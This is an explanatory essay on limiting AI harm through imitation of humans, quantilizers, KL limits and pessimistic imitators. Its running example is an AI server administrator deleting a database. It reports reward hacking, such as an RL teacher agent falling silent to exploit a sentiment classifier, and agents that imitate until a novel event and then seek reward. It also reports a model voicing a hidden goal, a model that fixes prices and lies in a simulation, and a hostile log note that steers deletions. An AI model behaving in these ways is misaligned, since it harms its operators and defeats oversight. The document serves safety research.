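Opryshko and colleagues propose filtering an agent's training experience instead of penalising distance. When the agent receives a surprising reward, their method simulates a short period of further training with and without that experience. It scores both results using the agent's current estimates of reward and value, and discards the experience if including it lowers the score. In all four grid worlds and three simulated robot tasks, this performed about as well as training on the true reward. On the robot tasks, training took 1.8 to 4.2 times as long as usual. The method needs initial data free of cheating, and it can't detect a flaw that the agent's estimates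 already share. An administrator that had learned from ordinary sessions to value freed disk space could therefore keep an experience in which it was rewarded for deleting a database because that freed a lot of space.

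## Learned models of humans in new situations

In practice, developers don't know the operators' distribution of sessions. They have recordings and a model trained on those recordings to predict what an operator would do next. A quantilizer or a KL-penalised agent stays close to the model, which protects the company only if the model is close to the operators' actual behaviour. The model may not be close in situations that the recordings don't cover.

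### The probability a model has to leave

The 100,000 recorded sessions contain no deletion, but a good predictor shouldn't assign deletions zero probability. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard estimate that starts by treating every rate as equally likely, gives an event a probability of $1/(n+2)$ after $n$ sessions without it. Here that is about ten deletions per million sessions, ten times the operators' true rate. The estimate would be the same if the operators would never delete a database.

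This caution does little harm in a model that only makes predictions, but it matters once a second system optimises against the model. A quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of the model's sessions could delete the database up to 100 times per million sessions, compared with at most ten for the same quantilizer on the true human distribution. An agent with a limit on its KL divergence from the base policy can delete it far more often. If the base policy does something with probability $p$, a policy that does it every time has a divergence of at least $\ln(1/p)$ from the base. Deleting the database in every session therefore requires a divergence of at least 13.8 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) from the operators, but only 11.5 from the model. If the operators would never delete it, the divergence from them is infinite, while the minimum divergence from the model is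 still 11.5 nats.

*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses a short counterexample to show that small divergences from human to model and from agent to model put no limit on the divergence from agent to human. Suppose operators never type a certain command, but the model gives it a 0.5% probability in each session. The divergence from the operators to the model is about 0.005, so the model does very well on the measure that training minimises. An agent that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model but infinite divergence from the operators, because it sometimes types the command.

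More recordings help only slowly in familiar situations. Ten times as many sessions without a deletion would add only 2.3 nats to the penalty for deleting the database every time. In new situations, the model has no such counts and has to generalise. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) treats this ability to generalise as an advantage over plain imitation, because a model that predicts people can also predict people more capable than any in its data. But nobody can check such predictions against recordings.

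### Waiting for something new

Cohen and colleagues' main theorem shows that a KL limit may achieve little in new situations, even with an ideal predictor. The predictor is *Solomonoff induction*, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of every possible computer program. A program of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs count for more, and programs that predict the data badly lose weight. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but it is a standard idealisation of careful, open-minded prediction.

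Any program that predicts the operators well can be changed so that it behaves as before until some event $E$ first happens, then searches for a policy with a high reward and follows it. The changed program is longer by $\Delta$ bits, which cover descriptions of the event, the reward and the level of reward to aim for, plus a small constant for the search. The two programs make identical predictions until $E$ happens, so no amount of data from before then can change the ratio of their weights. The changed program keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original.

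The same change works for every program in the average, so the changed programs together have at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. Once $E$ happens, they all predict the reward-seeking policy $\pi^*$. For any sequence of actions after that point, the predictor $\xi$ therefore satisfies

$$\xi(\text{actions})\;\ge\;2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(\text{actions}),\qquad\text{so}\qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;\Delta\ln 2.$$

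The agent incurs this penalty only once, however long it acts. If $\Delta$ is 1,000 bits, the penalty is at most 693 nats, or about 0.0007 nats per step over a million steps. An agent can also save its budget by imitating the model until something new happens.

The limit doesn't depend on how many recordings the predictor has seen. With more data, the simplest events still to come take longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that this length grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. For example, reaching step one billion is a new event with a very short description. They compare this with self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

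The theorem is about reward, not harm. It becomes a warning if nearly maximal reward requires something dangerous, such as taking control of the process that determines the reward or, in the server example, deleting the database. The theorem is also weak for short tasks with a strict budget. With a total budget of 20 nats, the guarantee that a reward-seeking policy stays within budget holds only if the policy's whole description fits into 28 bits, which is hardly enough for a search program. Cohen and colleagues ran experiments on the separate question of whether real models leave ways to get high reward while using little of the budget.

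Switching from KL to total variation would make things worse. They prove that if an agent maximises reward within a limit on total variation, the only actions it makes more likely than the base policy does are reward-optimal ones, even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the human. Moving a given amount of probability uses up the same share of the limit whichever action receives it, so the agent moves as much as it can to the best-scoring action. The server administrator would therefore shift as much probability as the limit allows to deletions. KL at least penalises shifts towards rare actions more heavily and forbids any action that the base policy would never take.

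### The teacher who stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues simulated a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral, an openly available language model, wrote the student's lines, and an agent trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. Mixtral was also the agent's base policy. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1, with higher rewards for more positive replies. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

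Cohen and colleagues struggled to find a workable weight for the usual KL penalty. At a lower weight, the agent ignored the penalty once it found a strategy with a high enough reward, and at a higher weight it never learned anything. They therefore built a hard limit into the agent's network, allowing either 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence over the whole conversation. They trained three agents with 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it collected much less reward than the others.

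An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5. The agents with 20 nats used much of their budget early in the conversation to switch to saying nothing, and the student then said nothing back. Mixtral found continued silence so predictable that it used almost none of the remaining budget. These agents also changed from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the conversation. The agents with 10 nats had too small a budget to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies from the student, but they used nearly all of it to move towards the same behaviour.

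Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the first teacher in each pair won.

| Teachers compared | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral without training | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| 10 nats against Mixtral without training | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% | 14.3% |

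Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total budget, which halved the budget per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch, even though a smaller budget per token might be expected to make the agents behave more like Mixtral. They advise developers to track the total KL divergence, not the amount per token.

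If a policy is within 10 nats of the base policy and always behaves in a certain way, the base policy must behave that way in at least one in $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the agents are further from human teachers than from the model of those teachers. But this is a judgement about the training data, and they did not measure how often real teachers fall silent.

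The experiment also doesn't test the step in the theoretical argument where the policy is simple to describe *because* it maximises reward. Silence is simple for a different reason and just happens to score well with this classifier. Cohen and colleagues describe the outcome as bad but not catastrophic, and consider both Mixtral and their training too weak to show the full failure. They did show that a reinforcement learner can find a simple behaviour that is unlikely under its base model, and then continue it with little further penalty.

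### Taking the lowest plausible probability

The proposed remedy is a different kind of base policy, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda designed for *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It keeps many candidate models of the human and repeats four steps:

1. Give each candidate a weight according to how well it has predicted the human's own choices so far.
2. Go down the list from the highest weight, and keep each candidate whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of itself and everything above it.
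3. For each available action, find the lowest probability that any of the remaining candidates gives it.
4. Choose an action with those probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the probability left over, ask the human to choose instead.

Suppose two candidates remain for an operator facing a full disk.

| Choice | Candidate A | Candidate B | Average | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
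| Clear old logs | 70% | 60% | 65% | 60% |
| Move files to another disk | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Delete the largest file | 0 | 10% | 5% | 0 |
| Ask the operator | | | | 10% |

An ordinary predictor that gave both candidates equal weight would assign deletion a 5% chance, which an optimiser could exploit. The cautious imitator never deletes the file itself, because one plausible candidate predicts that an operator wouldn't. It asks for help whenever the candidates' disagreement leaves it without an action to take.

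As long as the true model of the operator is among the candidates kept, the imitator's probability for a command can't exceed the operator's. Cohen and colleagues use this to fix the KL limit, and they describe the change as a move from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do". Lower base probabilities can only raise the divergence, so an agent within 10 nats of the cautious imitator is also within 10 nats of the real operator, and it can't do anything that operators never do.

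For harms that operators occasionally cause, the repaired limit is only as good as a KL limit on the true human distribution, which still lets a rare harm become far more common. The same inequality could instead support a quantilizer's bound. If an agent gives no session more than ten times its lowest plausible probability and asks for help with the remaining probability, its own choices can't make any harm more than ten times as likely as an operator would make it.

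The idea of assuming the worst among plausible models comes from Cohen and Hutter (2020), *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, who designed a reinforcement learner that works with a human mentor. They prove that it does at least about as well as the mentor while asking the mentor less and less often. They also argue informally that it would significantly outperform some mentors, which there is no reason to expect of an imitator.

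### How often it asks

An imitator that always asked would match the operators perfectly and save them no work. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda therefore prove a limit on asking. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$, $|A|$ the number of actions and $w$ the initial weight of the true model, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_t\theta_t^3\Bigr]\;\le\;S,\qquad\text{where}\qquad S=\frac{|A|}{\alpha^3}\Bigl(\frac{24}{w}+12\Bigr).$$

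The sum runs over the imitator's whole lifetime, so the probability of asking must fall towards zero, but the total number of questions can still grow without limit. For example, if the probability fell as $1/\sqrt t$, the sum of its cubes would be finite, but the expected number of questions would be infinite.

With two actions, $w=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.001$, $S$ is 504 billion. The theorem would then allow the imitator to query the human on each of 504 billion consecutive steps. A company running 10,000 sessions a day, each with 100 steps, would take about 1,400 years to complete that many steps.

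The one worked example went far better than this. In a simulated travel agency, an employee recommends restaurants to three clients. The employee includes each of four features, such as vegetarian options or a Michelin star, with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1 that depends on the client. With twelve probabilities to learn, there are 531,441 candidate models. A client leaves if the recommendations become at least 100 times more likely under some other set of preferences than under their own.

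Cohen, Hutter and Nanda set $\alpha$ to $10^{-14}$, which makes the imitator extremely cautious. At step 1,000 of one run, the candidate models it was still considering gave a certain recommendation probabilities between 11% and 44%, so it used 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked the employee about 487 times per run on average, and no client ever left. Only three eighths of the steps required a recommendation, so it asked in about 4% of those. If all the candidates start with equal weight, the theorem's limit for this example is about $2\times10^{50}$. The gap suggests that an easy problem requires far less asking than the theorem's limit implies. But the true model was one of the candidates by design, and each question was informative about a small, separate part of the problem.

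### How rare a harm has to be

The imitator either chooses a command itself or asks the operator to choose. The probability that it chooses any given command itself is at most the probability that the operator would choose it. Counting both cases, a command is at most $1+\theta_t$ times as likely as it would be with the operator in charge. These factors multiply over a session.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda combine this with the limit on asking to prove that unlikely events stay unlikely. The difficulty is that the limit on asking is an average over all runs, and a harmful event might happen mainly in unusual runs with a great deal of asking. If the imitator causes an event with probability $P_I$ and the operators cause it with probability $P_H$, their proof gives, for a run of $t$ steps,

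$$P_I\;\le\;P_H\,\exp\!\left[\left(\frac{t^2 S}{P_I}\right)^{1/3}\right].$$

The published theorem solves this inequality for $P_I$. For 100 steps and the same settings as before, $t^2S$ is about $5\times10^{15}$, and its cube root is about 171,000. The inequality therefore allows $P_I$ to be 1, meaning that the harm is certain, unless the operators' probability is below about $e^{-171{,}000}$, a decimal with more than 74,000 zeros after the point. For the inequality to limit deletions to ten per million sessions, the operators' rate would have to be about $e^{-8{,}000{,}000}$.

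A quantilizer's factor of ten is the same whether the human rate is one in a million or one in $10^{74{,}000}$. The theorem on unlikely events has no fixed factor. Its limit goes to zero as the human probability does, but only as fast as a power of the logarithm of that probability.

The step-by-step factors from the same proof are more useful for short sessions, as the table shows for 100 steps.

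| Limit on the chance of asking at each step | Most that any event's probability can be multiplied by |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7 |
| 10% | 13,800 |
| No limit | $2^{100}$, or about $10^{30}$ |

Even the last row is far better than $e^{171{,}000}$, and with these settings the theorem gives a better limit only for runs longer than about 1.5 trillion steps. The first row is a true multiplicative bound, stricter than that of a quantilizer keeping the top tenth. This suggests letting the imitator work alone only once it has almost no reason to ask. The factors are also conservative, since an imitator that asks at every step leaves every choice to the operator and so has a real factor of one.

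All of these limits hold only while the true model is among the candidates kept. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that it stays there forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, which is 99% in this example. The remaining 1% applies once to the imitator's entire run, not to each session, but if the true model drops out, nothing limits the damage afterwards. Reducing that risk to five in a million would mean lowering $\alpha$ to $5\times10^{-7}$, which would make $S$, the limit on asking, eight billion times larger. A long initial period of observation could help by raising the true model's weight, provided that the rival candidates soon make different predictions.

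### What has to be true of the operators

Like Foster and colleagues' bound for cloning, the guarantee assumes that one of the candidates is exactly right about the operators. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this is often unrealistic. If every candidate shares a mistake, the imitator detects no disagreement and makes the mistake without asking. For example, all the candidates might have learned that operators delete the largest old file on a full disk, because that file was never a database in the recordings.

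*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) studies learners that cannot reproduce their demonstrator everywhere, for instance because a robot sees or moves differently from a person. Such a learner must make some mistakes, and it needs to interact with the environment to find out which ones are harmful. The paper proves that an efficient method can avoid compounding errors under a certain condition on the available policies. This helps only with mistakes the learner can safely make while it is learning, which excludes irreversible ones such as deleting the only copy of a database.

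The other assumption, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda call fairness, is that the world and the human respond to an action in the same way whether the imitator or the human chose it. Staff might break this assumption by sending riskier requests to a machine than to a colleague. Operators might also break it, because someone who has worked on a server for an hour knows things that someone called in to choose a single command doesn't, and may choose differently. The theory does not require the environment to restart after each session, so it covers a company that has only one database to lose.

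### Attempts at practical versions

Nobody yet knows how to run this imitator with large neural networks. An obvious approximation is to train several networks and treat them as the plausible candidates. Cohen and colleagues think this may be progress, but they are reluctant to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

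*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a similar method. It draws a response from one of several models, chosen at random. The probability of accepting the response is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities that the models give it, divided by the average of all their probabilities for it. After $R$ rejections, the system gives no answer. For any set of harmful responses, known or unknown, the risk of producing one is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models. When $s$ and $R$ are both one, the system gives each response with exactly the lowest probability that any model assigns it. The cautious imitator does the same for single actions, but it would ask where this system abstains.

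This is a multiplicative bound, with $R$ in place of a quantilizer's $1/q$. But it compares the system with the safest models, not with people. If each model of the operators deletes the database ten times as often as the operators do, the bound starts from that higher rate. The method also needs the models to overlap, and long outputs make this difficult. Suppose two models agree on 95% of the probability at each step, and each puts the remaining 5% on commands that the other never uses. Over 100 steps, they would agree on only 0.6% of the probability, so a system with $s=R=1$ would almost always abstain.

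Kalai and colleagues tested consensus sampling on artificial data and on 30 image prompts. In the image test, one of three sources hid a fictitious credit card number in its pictures. Picking a source at random would return such a picture a third of the time, while consensus sampling never returned one. It abstained on 37% of prompts with $R=1$ and on none with $R=4$. With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could be as high as 12%, so the test demonstrates the mechanism but can't support a claim about rare harms. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) reports that an attacker who controls the unsafe models can sharply weaken the method, and proposes a variant that identifies and excludes such models.

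Other work also has the agent ask a human for help, but when a situation is unfamiliar rather than when there is disagreement. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) describe an agent that asks a mentor whenever its current state is too far from every earlier state in which the mentor recommended the action it is about to take. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's and that the agent asks less and less often, even if some mistakes are permanent and no two states are ever the same. The proof assumes that the class of possible mentors is simple enough to learn and that an action that is safe in one state is nearly as safe in similar ones. The second assumption could fail in a case like GitLab's, if the description of a state barely distinguished the two servers.

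How often the algorithm asks depends heavily on how many numbers it takes to describe a state. Over a million steps, ignoring constants, it asks about 3% of the time with one number, 53% with ten and 93% with a hundred. Its safety guarantee is additive and improves slowly. With one number, the bound on the extra chance of catastrophe shrinks as one over the fourth root of the number of steps, so even ignoring the bound's other factors, it would take $10^{20}$ steps to reach one in 100,000.

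*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025) shows that unless the mentor comes from a learnable class, any algorithm must either keep asking for help at a constant rate or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) replaces the mentor with an option to do nothing. The agent explores only where it can guarantee that a mistake won't be catastrophic, so if every input is far from what it knows, it can't safely learn anything useful.

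A forum post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, outlines how one might train a pessimistic agent with ordinary machine learning. An adversary learns a model of the world that predicts as little reward for the agent as possible while still fitting the data nearly as well as the best model, and the agent trains inside that model. The post reports no experiments. According to the post, such an agent might be unable to act, because every option leads to disaster in some plausible model. It suggests being pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether the agent is lying. That would make the agent more useful but remove the protection against harms that nobody thought to list.

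Current agents also need to get better at asking for clarification. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) gives coding agents tasks with missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that they discover only as they work. Leading agents that could solve the tasks with full information were bad at deciding when to ask. Some were confident in wrong beliefs and didn't notice that they were missing information, while others noticed that they were uncertain but made the mistake anyway. Training a 32-billion-parameter model to ask better questions improved both its questions and its success rate, including on kinds of task it had not trained on. Even an agent that asks about unclear requests may still wipe the wrong disk, because the command may not seem unclear to it.

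## Where the margin fails even when the match is exact

Suppose the imitator's sessions have exactly the same distribution as the recorded ones, so that it deletes the database once in a million sessions, as the operators do. That rate comes from operators who did a certain amount of work, with certain permissions, among colleagues who knew they were dealing with a person. A company that replaces them with a machine usually changes several of these conditions.

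### Ten million sessions a day

Copies of a program are cheap to run, so one developer could supply AI administrators to thousands of companies. If human administrators lose a database in one session per million, an exact imitator running ten million sessions a day would lose ten databases a day on average, and a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of sessions could lose a hundred. Both would still be within their bounds, which limit the rate of harm but not the total.

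If the machine does work that people would otherwise have done, people would have lost just as many databases doing it. If the work is new, ten million useful sessions may well justify losing ten databases. This reply is reasonable for harms that society can absorb one at a time, but weaker for a harm that must not happen even once, such as a command that spreads through a shared network and wipes every company's servers. If operators would cause that in one session in a billion, the average wait for it would be about 270 years at a company running 10,000 sessions a day, but only 100 days at ten million sessions a day. Restoring the longer wait would require an administrator a thousand times safer per session than the operators, which copying them can't produce.

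### Copies that make the same mistake

Matching the distribution of single sessions also doesn't determine how sessions on different servers are related. Suppose a software update reaches ten million servers on the same day, and each server's administrator has a one-in-a-million chance of responding by deleting the database. Human administrators decide separately. Copies of one system that share their random numbers would all respond identically, so they would delete either every database or none, even though each copy on its own matches the administrators exactly.

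| | Operators who decide separately | Copies that all decide alike |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of databases lost | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of losing at least one | 99.995% | 0.0001% |
| Chance of losing all ten million | Practically zero | 0.0001% |

Quantilizers that share random numbers have the same problem, and for them the last figure could be ten times as high. Giving each copy its own random numbers would solve the problem for an exact imitator. But real models imitate inexactly, and copies with the same weights tend to misjudge the same questions. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.68 between the errors of separate runs of the same model. At that correlation, ten forecasters are equivalent to only $10/(1+9\times0.68)$, or about 1.4, independent ones. A market of ten copies answered 67.6% of questions correctly,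 no better than the 70.2% one copy alone scored.

Using models from different developers helps less than one might hope, because their errors are correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they had different developers and designs. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions. Any group of forecasters would show some of that correlation, because a surprising outcome makes everyone wrong in the same direction. People share errors too, so the relevant comparison is between models and people.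 Kim and colleagues cite one by Wenger and Kenett, who found that models' answers to creative tasks resembled each other much more than people's did.

Shared errors weaken any arrangement in which one copy checks another. Suppose a second administrator must approve every deletion, and each administrator misses 1% of dangerous deletions. If their errors are independent, both miss a given dangerous deletion one time in 10,000. If their errors have a correlation of 0.68, the chance is $0.01^2+0.68\times0.01\times0.99$, or 0.68%, 68 times as high. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) raises the same concern about safety designs that rely on their components failing under different conditions.

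### Permissions, speed and how people treat a machine

The operators' low rate also depends on how often they had the opportunity to do damage. Suppose they needed a supervisor's permission to work on the live database, received it in one session in 100, and deleted the database in one in 10,000 of those sessions. That gives the usual rate of one in a million. If the company gives the imitator permanent access, the deletion rate rises to one in 10,000, even though the imitator does exactly what the operators did when they had access.

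Speed has a similar effect. If a system works a hundred times as fast as a person, it will run a hundred times as many commands in the minute a colleague takes to notice a mistake.

People may also respond differently to a machine, which would break the fairness assumption behind the cautious imitator's guarantee. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) came close to testing a perfect imitator, because its "AI" players were people. The 2,234 participants bargained in groups of three over how to split 12 points, and any two could make a deal without the third. The screen labelled each opponent as human or AI. Nobody saw their own label, so a label could affect a player's results only through the other players' behaviour.

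In groups with both labels, the players presented as AI earned about 18% less. Most of the gap came from getting smaller shares in the deals they joined, and the rest came from being left out of deals. The gap showed little sign of shrinking over ten rounds, or of being smaller when the instructions described the AI as acting for a person. The harm was a smaller payment in an online game, so we can't tell from the experiment whether serious accidents would become more common. It does show that identical actors can get different results because of what others believe they are.

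Evidence on cheating is closer to the safety question. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022) cites an experiment by Cohn and colleagues in which people cheated about three times as much when they dealt with a machine instead of a person. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues found that people asked machines for more cheating when they didn't have to give precise instructions. The machines were also far more likely than human agents to carry out fully unethical instructions. Specific prohibitions usually reduced this compliance but did not eliminate it.

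An exact imitator would refuse as often as people do, so it would be no more obedient than they are, but it would still receive the extra requests that people make of machines. If it received three times as many requests to falsify a log as a human colleague would, it would falsify three times as many logs.

### Whose behaviour is in the record

So far the demonstrators have been one company's operators, most of them careful. Language models learn from text by and about all kinds of people, including careless and malicious ones, and about fictional characters. A model that matches all this text matches the bad parts too, and the context determines which part it continues.

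Suppose the database is deleted in one session in a million in the server records, and half of those deletions were deliberate, so that one session in two million comes from a saboteur. Suppose also that a certain hostile note appears in every saboteur's log and in one ordinary session in two million. Half of the sessions that contain the note are then sabotage, and an imitator that matches the records exactly will delete the database in half of the sessions where it finds the note. The average over recorded sessions is still one in a million, but anyone who can write to the log can plant the note and raise the chance of deletion in that session to one half.

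The table compares an exact imitator with a quantilizer that keeps the top tenth of what operators would do in the same circumstances.

| Circumstances | Deletions per million sessions: exact imitator | Quantilizer, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 1 | 10 |
| Permanent access to the live database | 100 | 1,000 |
| Hostile note in the log | 500,000 | 1,000,000 |

Telling a model to continue as a good person helps, but *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out that the model may produce someone who only thinks they are good.

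*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes AI assistants in similar terms. In this account, a language model first learns to simulate many characters from its training text, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. This would explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, because the examples are evidence that the assistant is a malicious character. When the user in the training examples explicitly asks for insecure code, the broader change doesn't appear. Fiction also influences the assistant's character. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about hiding a secret goal, the model supplied the goal of making paperclips, a stock example from stories of AI takeover.

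In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the influence of such stories by training four language models from scratch on different amounts of text about AI. They gave each model thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving its developers or avoiding shutdown. The scenarios were divided into two sets, and the documents added to the training data covered situations like those in only one set. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

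| Text about AI in the training data | Questions covered by the added documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Usual amount | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Usual amount, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Usual amount, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text about AI, and the benefit lasted. After identical further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with more good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on the usual text. Bad examples had a less consistent effect. They made no difference on the second set of questions, and after further training the model that had seen more of them did better than the usual one. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, but the results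 suggest that developers can improve a base distribution by choosing its demonstrators, which would help a quantilizer as much as an imitator.

### Is human behaviour a safe place to start?

The argument for starting from human behaviour is that human-like acts carry human-like risk. Byrnes (2025) defends a version of this for language models in *Foom & Doom 2*, but expects later kinds of AI to be far more dangerous. Training a model to predict text turns what people wrote directly into what the model does. Kindness in ordinary text is seldom the first step of a scheme, so a model that reproduces it seldom reproduces a scheme.

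Byrnes thinks that later training mostly favours some of these learned patterns over others. In a partly made-up example, a model's chance of producing a difficult proof is $10^{-50}$ before any training, 0.1% after learning from text and 30% after later training. The last increase is a factor of 300, which a quantilizer could achieve by keeping the top 1/300 of its options. Even if later training never made any behaviour more than 300 times as likely, it could raise deletions from one to 300 per million sessions.

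Human-like behaviour can also be bad. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to maximise a business's profits, fixed prices with competitors and lied in negotiations. They expect dangerous behaviour to come from recognisable traits such as ambition, paranoia or resentment. That would make the behaviour easier to look for, but it would not justify giving such a system unlimited access.

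#### The actress and her part

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, argues that a system can predict people well without resembling them. Anyone can make up a nonsense word, but predicting which word a particular person will make up is much harder. Some text on the internet pairs a password-like string with its scrambled form. Predicting the original from the scrambled form requires breaking the code, even though the pair was easy to produce. Training on prediction therefore keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level. An actress can play a person, mistakes included, without being prone to those mistakes herself. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if systems trained on this task thought as humans do.

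Several commenters on the essay accept that the task is not capped at human ability but reject the conclusion drawn from this. One notes that the argument is about the training task, whereas the essay's title makes a claim about the trained model. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that people are predictors in the same way, since brains predict upcoming sensory input. The task alone therefore does not determine how a model thinks. When a model has limited computing power, the way to predict a person's conclusion that takes the least computation may be to follow the steps of their reasoning. Another commenter thinks the dispute matters less and less in practice, because developers now add synthetic data and reinforcement learning to the prediction of human text.

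Like the actress in Yudkowsky's argument, a system that imitates humans may have abilities it doesn't show. These don't matter while it matches human behaviour, because harm depends on what a system does and not on what it computes inside. The same is true when a quantilizer selects among the system's outputs. The hidden abilities become a safety problem if the system can stop matching human behaviour.

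#### Matching in training and not afterwards

A perfect record in training can't rule this out, just as it can't rule out the changed programs in Cohen and colleagues' theorem. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on how likely it is. At one extreme, the network has alien goals of its own and the assistant is a mask. At the other, the network resembles an operating system, and only the characters running on it have goals.

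Outside the chat format, trained assistants mostly continue text as they would have before assistant training, with no sign of a separate agenda. But in one test, a user's message described a coin toss that would decide between a harmless probability question and a request for help with poisoning a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5, asked only to continue the user's text, wrote the outcome that led to the harmless question 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many variants of the test, the model from before assistant training usually treated the two outcomes as about equally likely. The assistant's preferences had changed a prediction about a coin. The change was benign here, but it shows that later training can affect behaviour that nobody meant to train.

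A character in the dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes* (2023) finds some reassurance in the fact that when language models stop imitating people, they tend to become incompetent, for example by repeating one phrase endlessly, rather than skilfully pursuing some other goal. The opposing character replies that this only confirms that good behaviour is limited to situations like those in training. In the server administrator's case, incompetence offers little protection, because deleting a database takes one short command.

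Bostock's *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* (2026) raises a longer-term version of the worry. No training text shows how a kind superintelligence behaves, so a model trained to superintelligence would have to extrapolate, and it might do so differently from a person who had become equally capable. One commenter replies that traits reinforced throughout training should mostly persist as ability grows. Another points out that humans who enhanced their own intelligence would have no example to follow either. The quantilizer bound doesn't resolve this dispute, because it compares an act with how often humans would do it, and no human has acted with those abilities.

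#### Human-like acts, chosen for another purpose

Selecting among human-like behaviours can change how common each kind is. Byrnes divides a model's behaviour after learning from text into kindness that lasts, kindness that would end in betrayal given the chance, and behaviour that is grumpy or incoherent. Training that rewards kindness removes the grumpy or incoherent behaviour but rewards both kinds of kindness equally, so both grow by the same factor. A quantilizer can have the same effect. If one session in 1,000 conceals a plot and the quantilizer discards the worse half, at most two in 1,000 will conceal one. Byrnes is more worried about training that rewards success by any means, where deceptive behaviour may score higher than honest behaviour. That is also the worst case for a quantilizer, but a quantilizer can make deceptive behaviour at most $1/q$ times as common, while ordinary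 reinforcement learning has no such limit.

The selection can serve a goal that none of the imitated people have. Marks and colleagues imagine an assistant trained to keep users engaged, which learns to switch to whichever character the current user finds most engaging. Each reply would look like something a person might write, and no single character would be trying to hold the user's attention. An exact imitator of whole conversations couldn't do this more often than people do, so the objection applies more strongly to a quantilizer. A quantilizer that sampled from the top tenth of whole conversations could make the pattern at most ten times as common as it is among people. If it chose each reply separately, the factors of ten would multiply across replies and could make the pattern almost certain.

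## Testing a trained system for rare harms

A company that replaces its operators with a trained AI administrator needs evidence that the system deletes databases at most ten times as often as the operators did. It has to define what counts as a deletion, estimate both rates, and work out how large the ratio between them could be. Ordinary testing can do this for common accidents, but it takes a very large number of trials for accidents that happen one time in a million.

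### Deciding what to count

*Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes between the probability of failure, the rate of events and their expected severity. Which of these is measured can change whether a system passes a test. An AI administrator that works ten times as fast as a person could match the human deletion rate per session and still delete ten times as many databases per hour. The definition of the measure also has to specify the servers, permissions and requests, since the safety margin can disappear when these change.

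Unlike a quantilizer's bound, a test can cover only the harms that its designers define.

### The operators' rate

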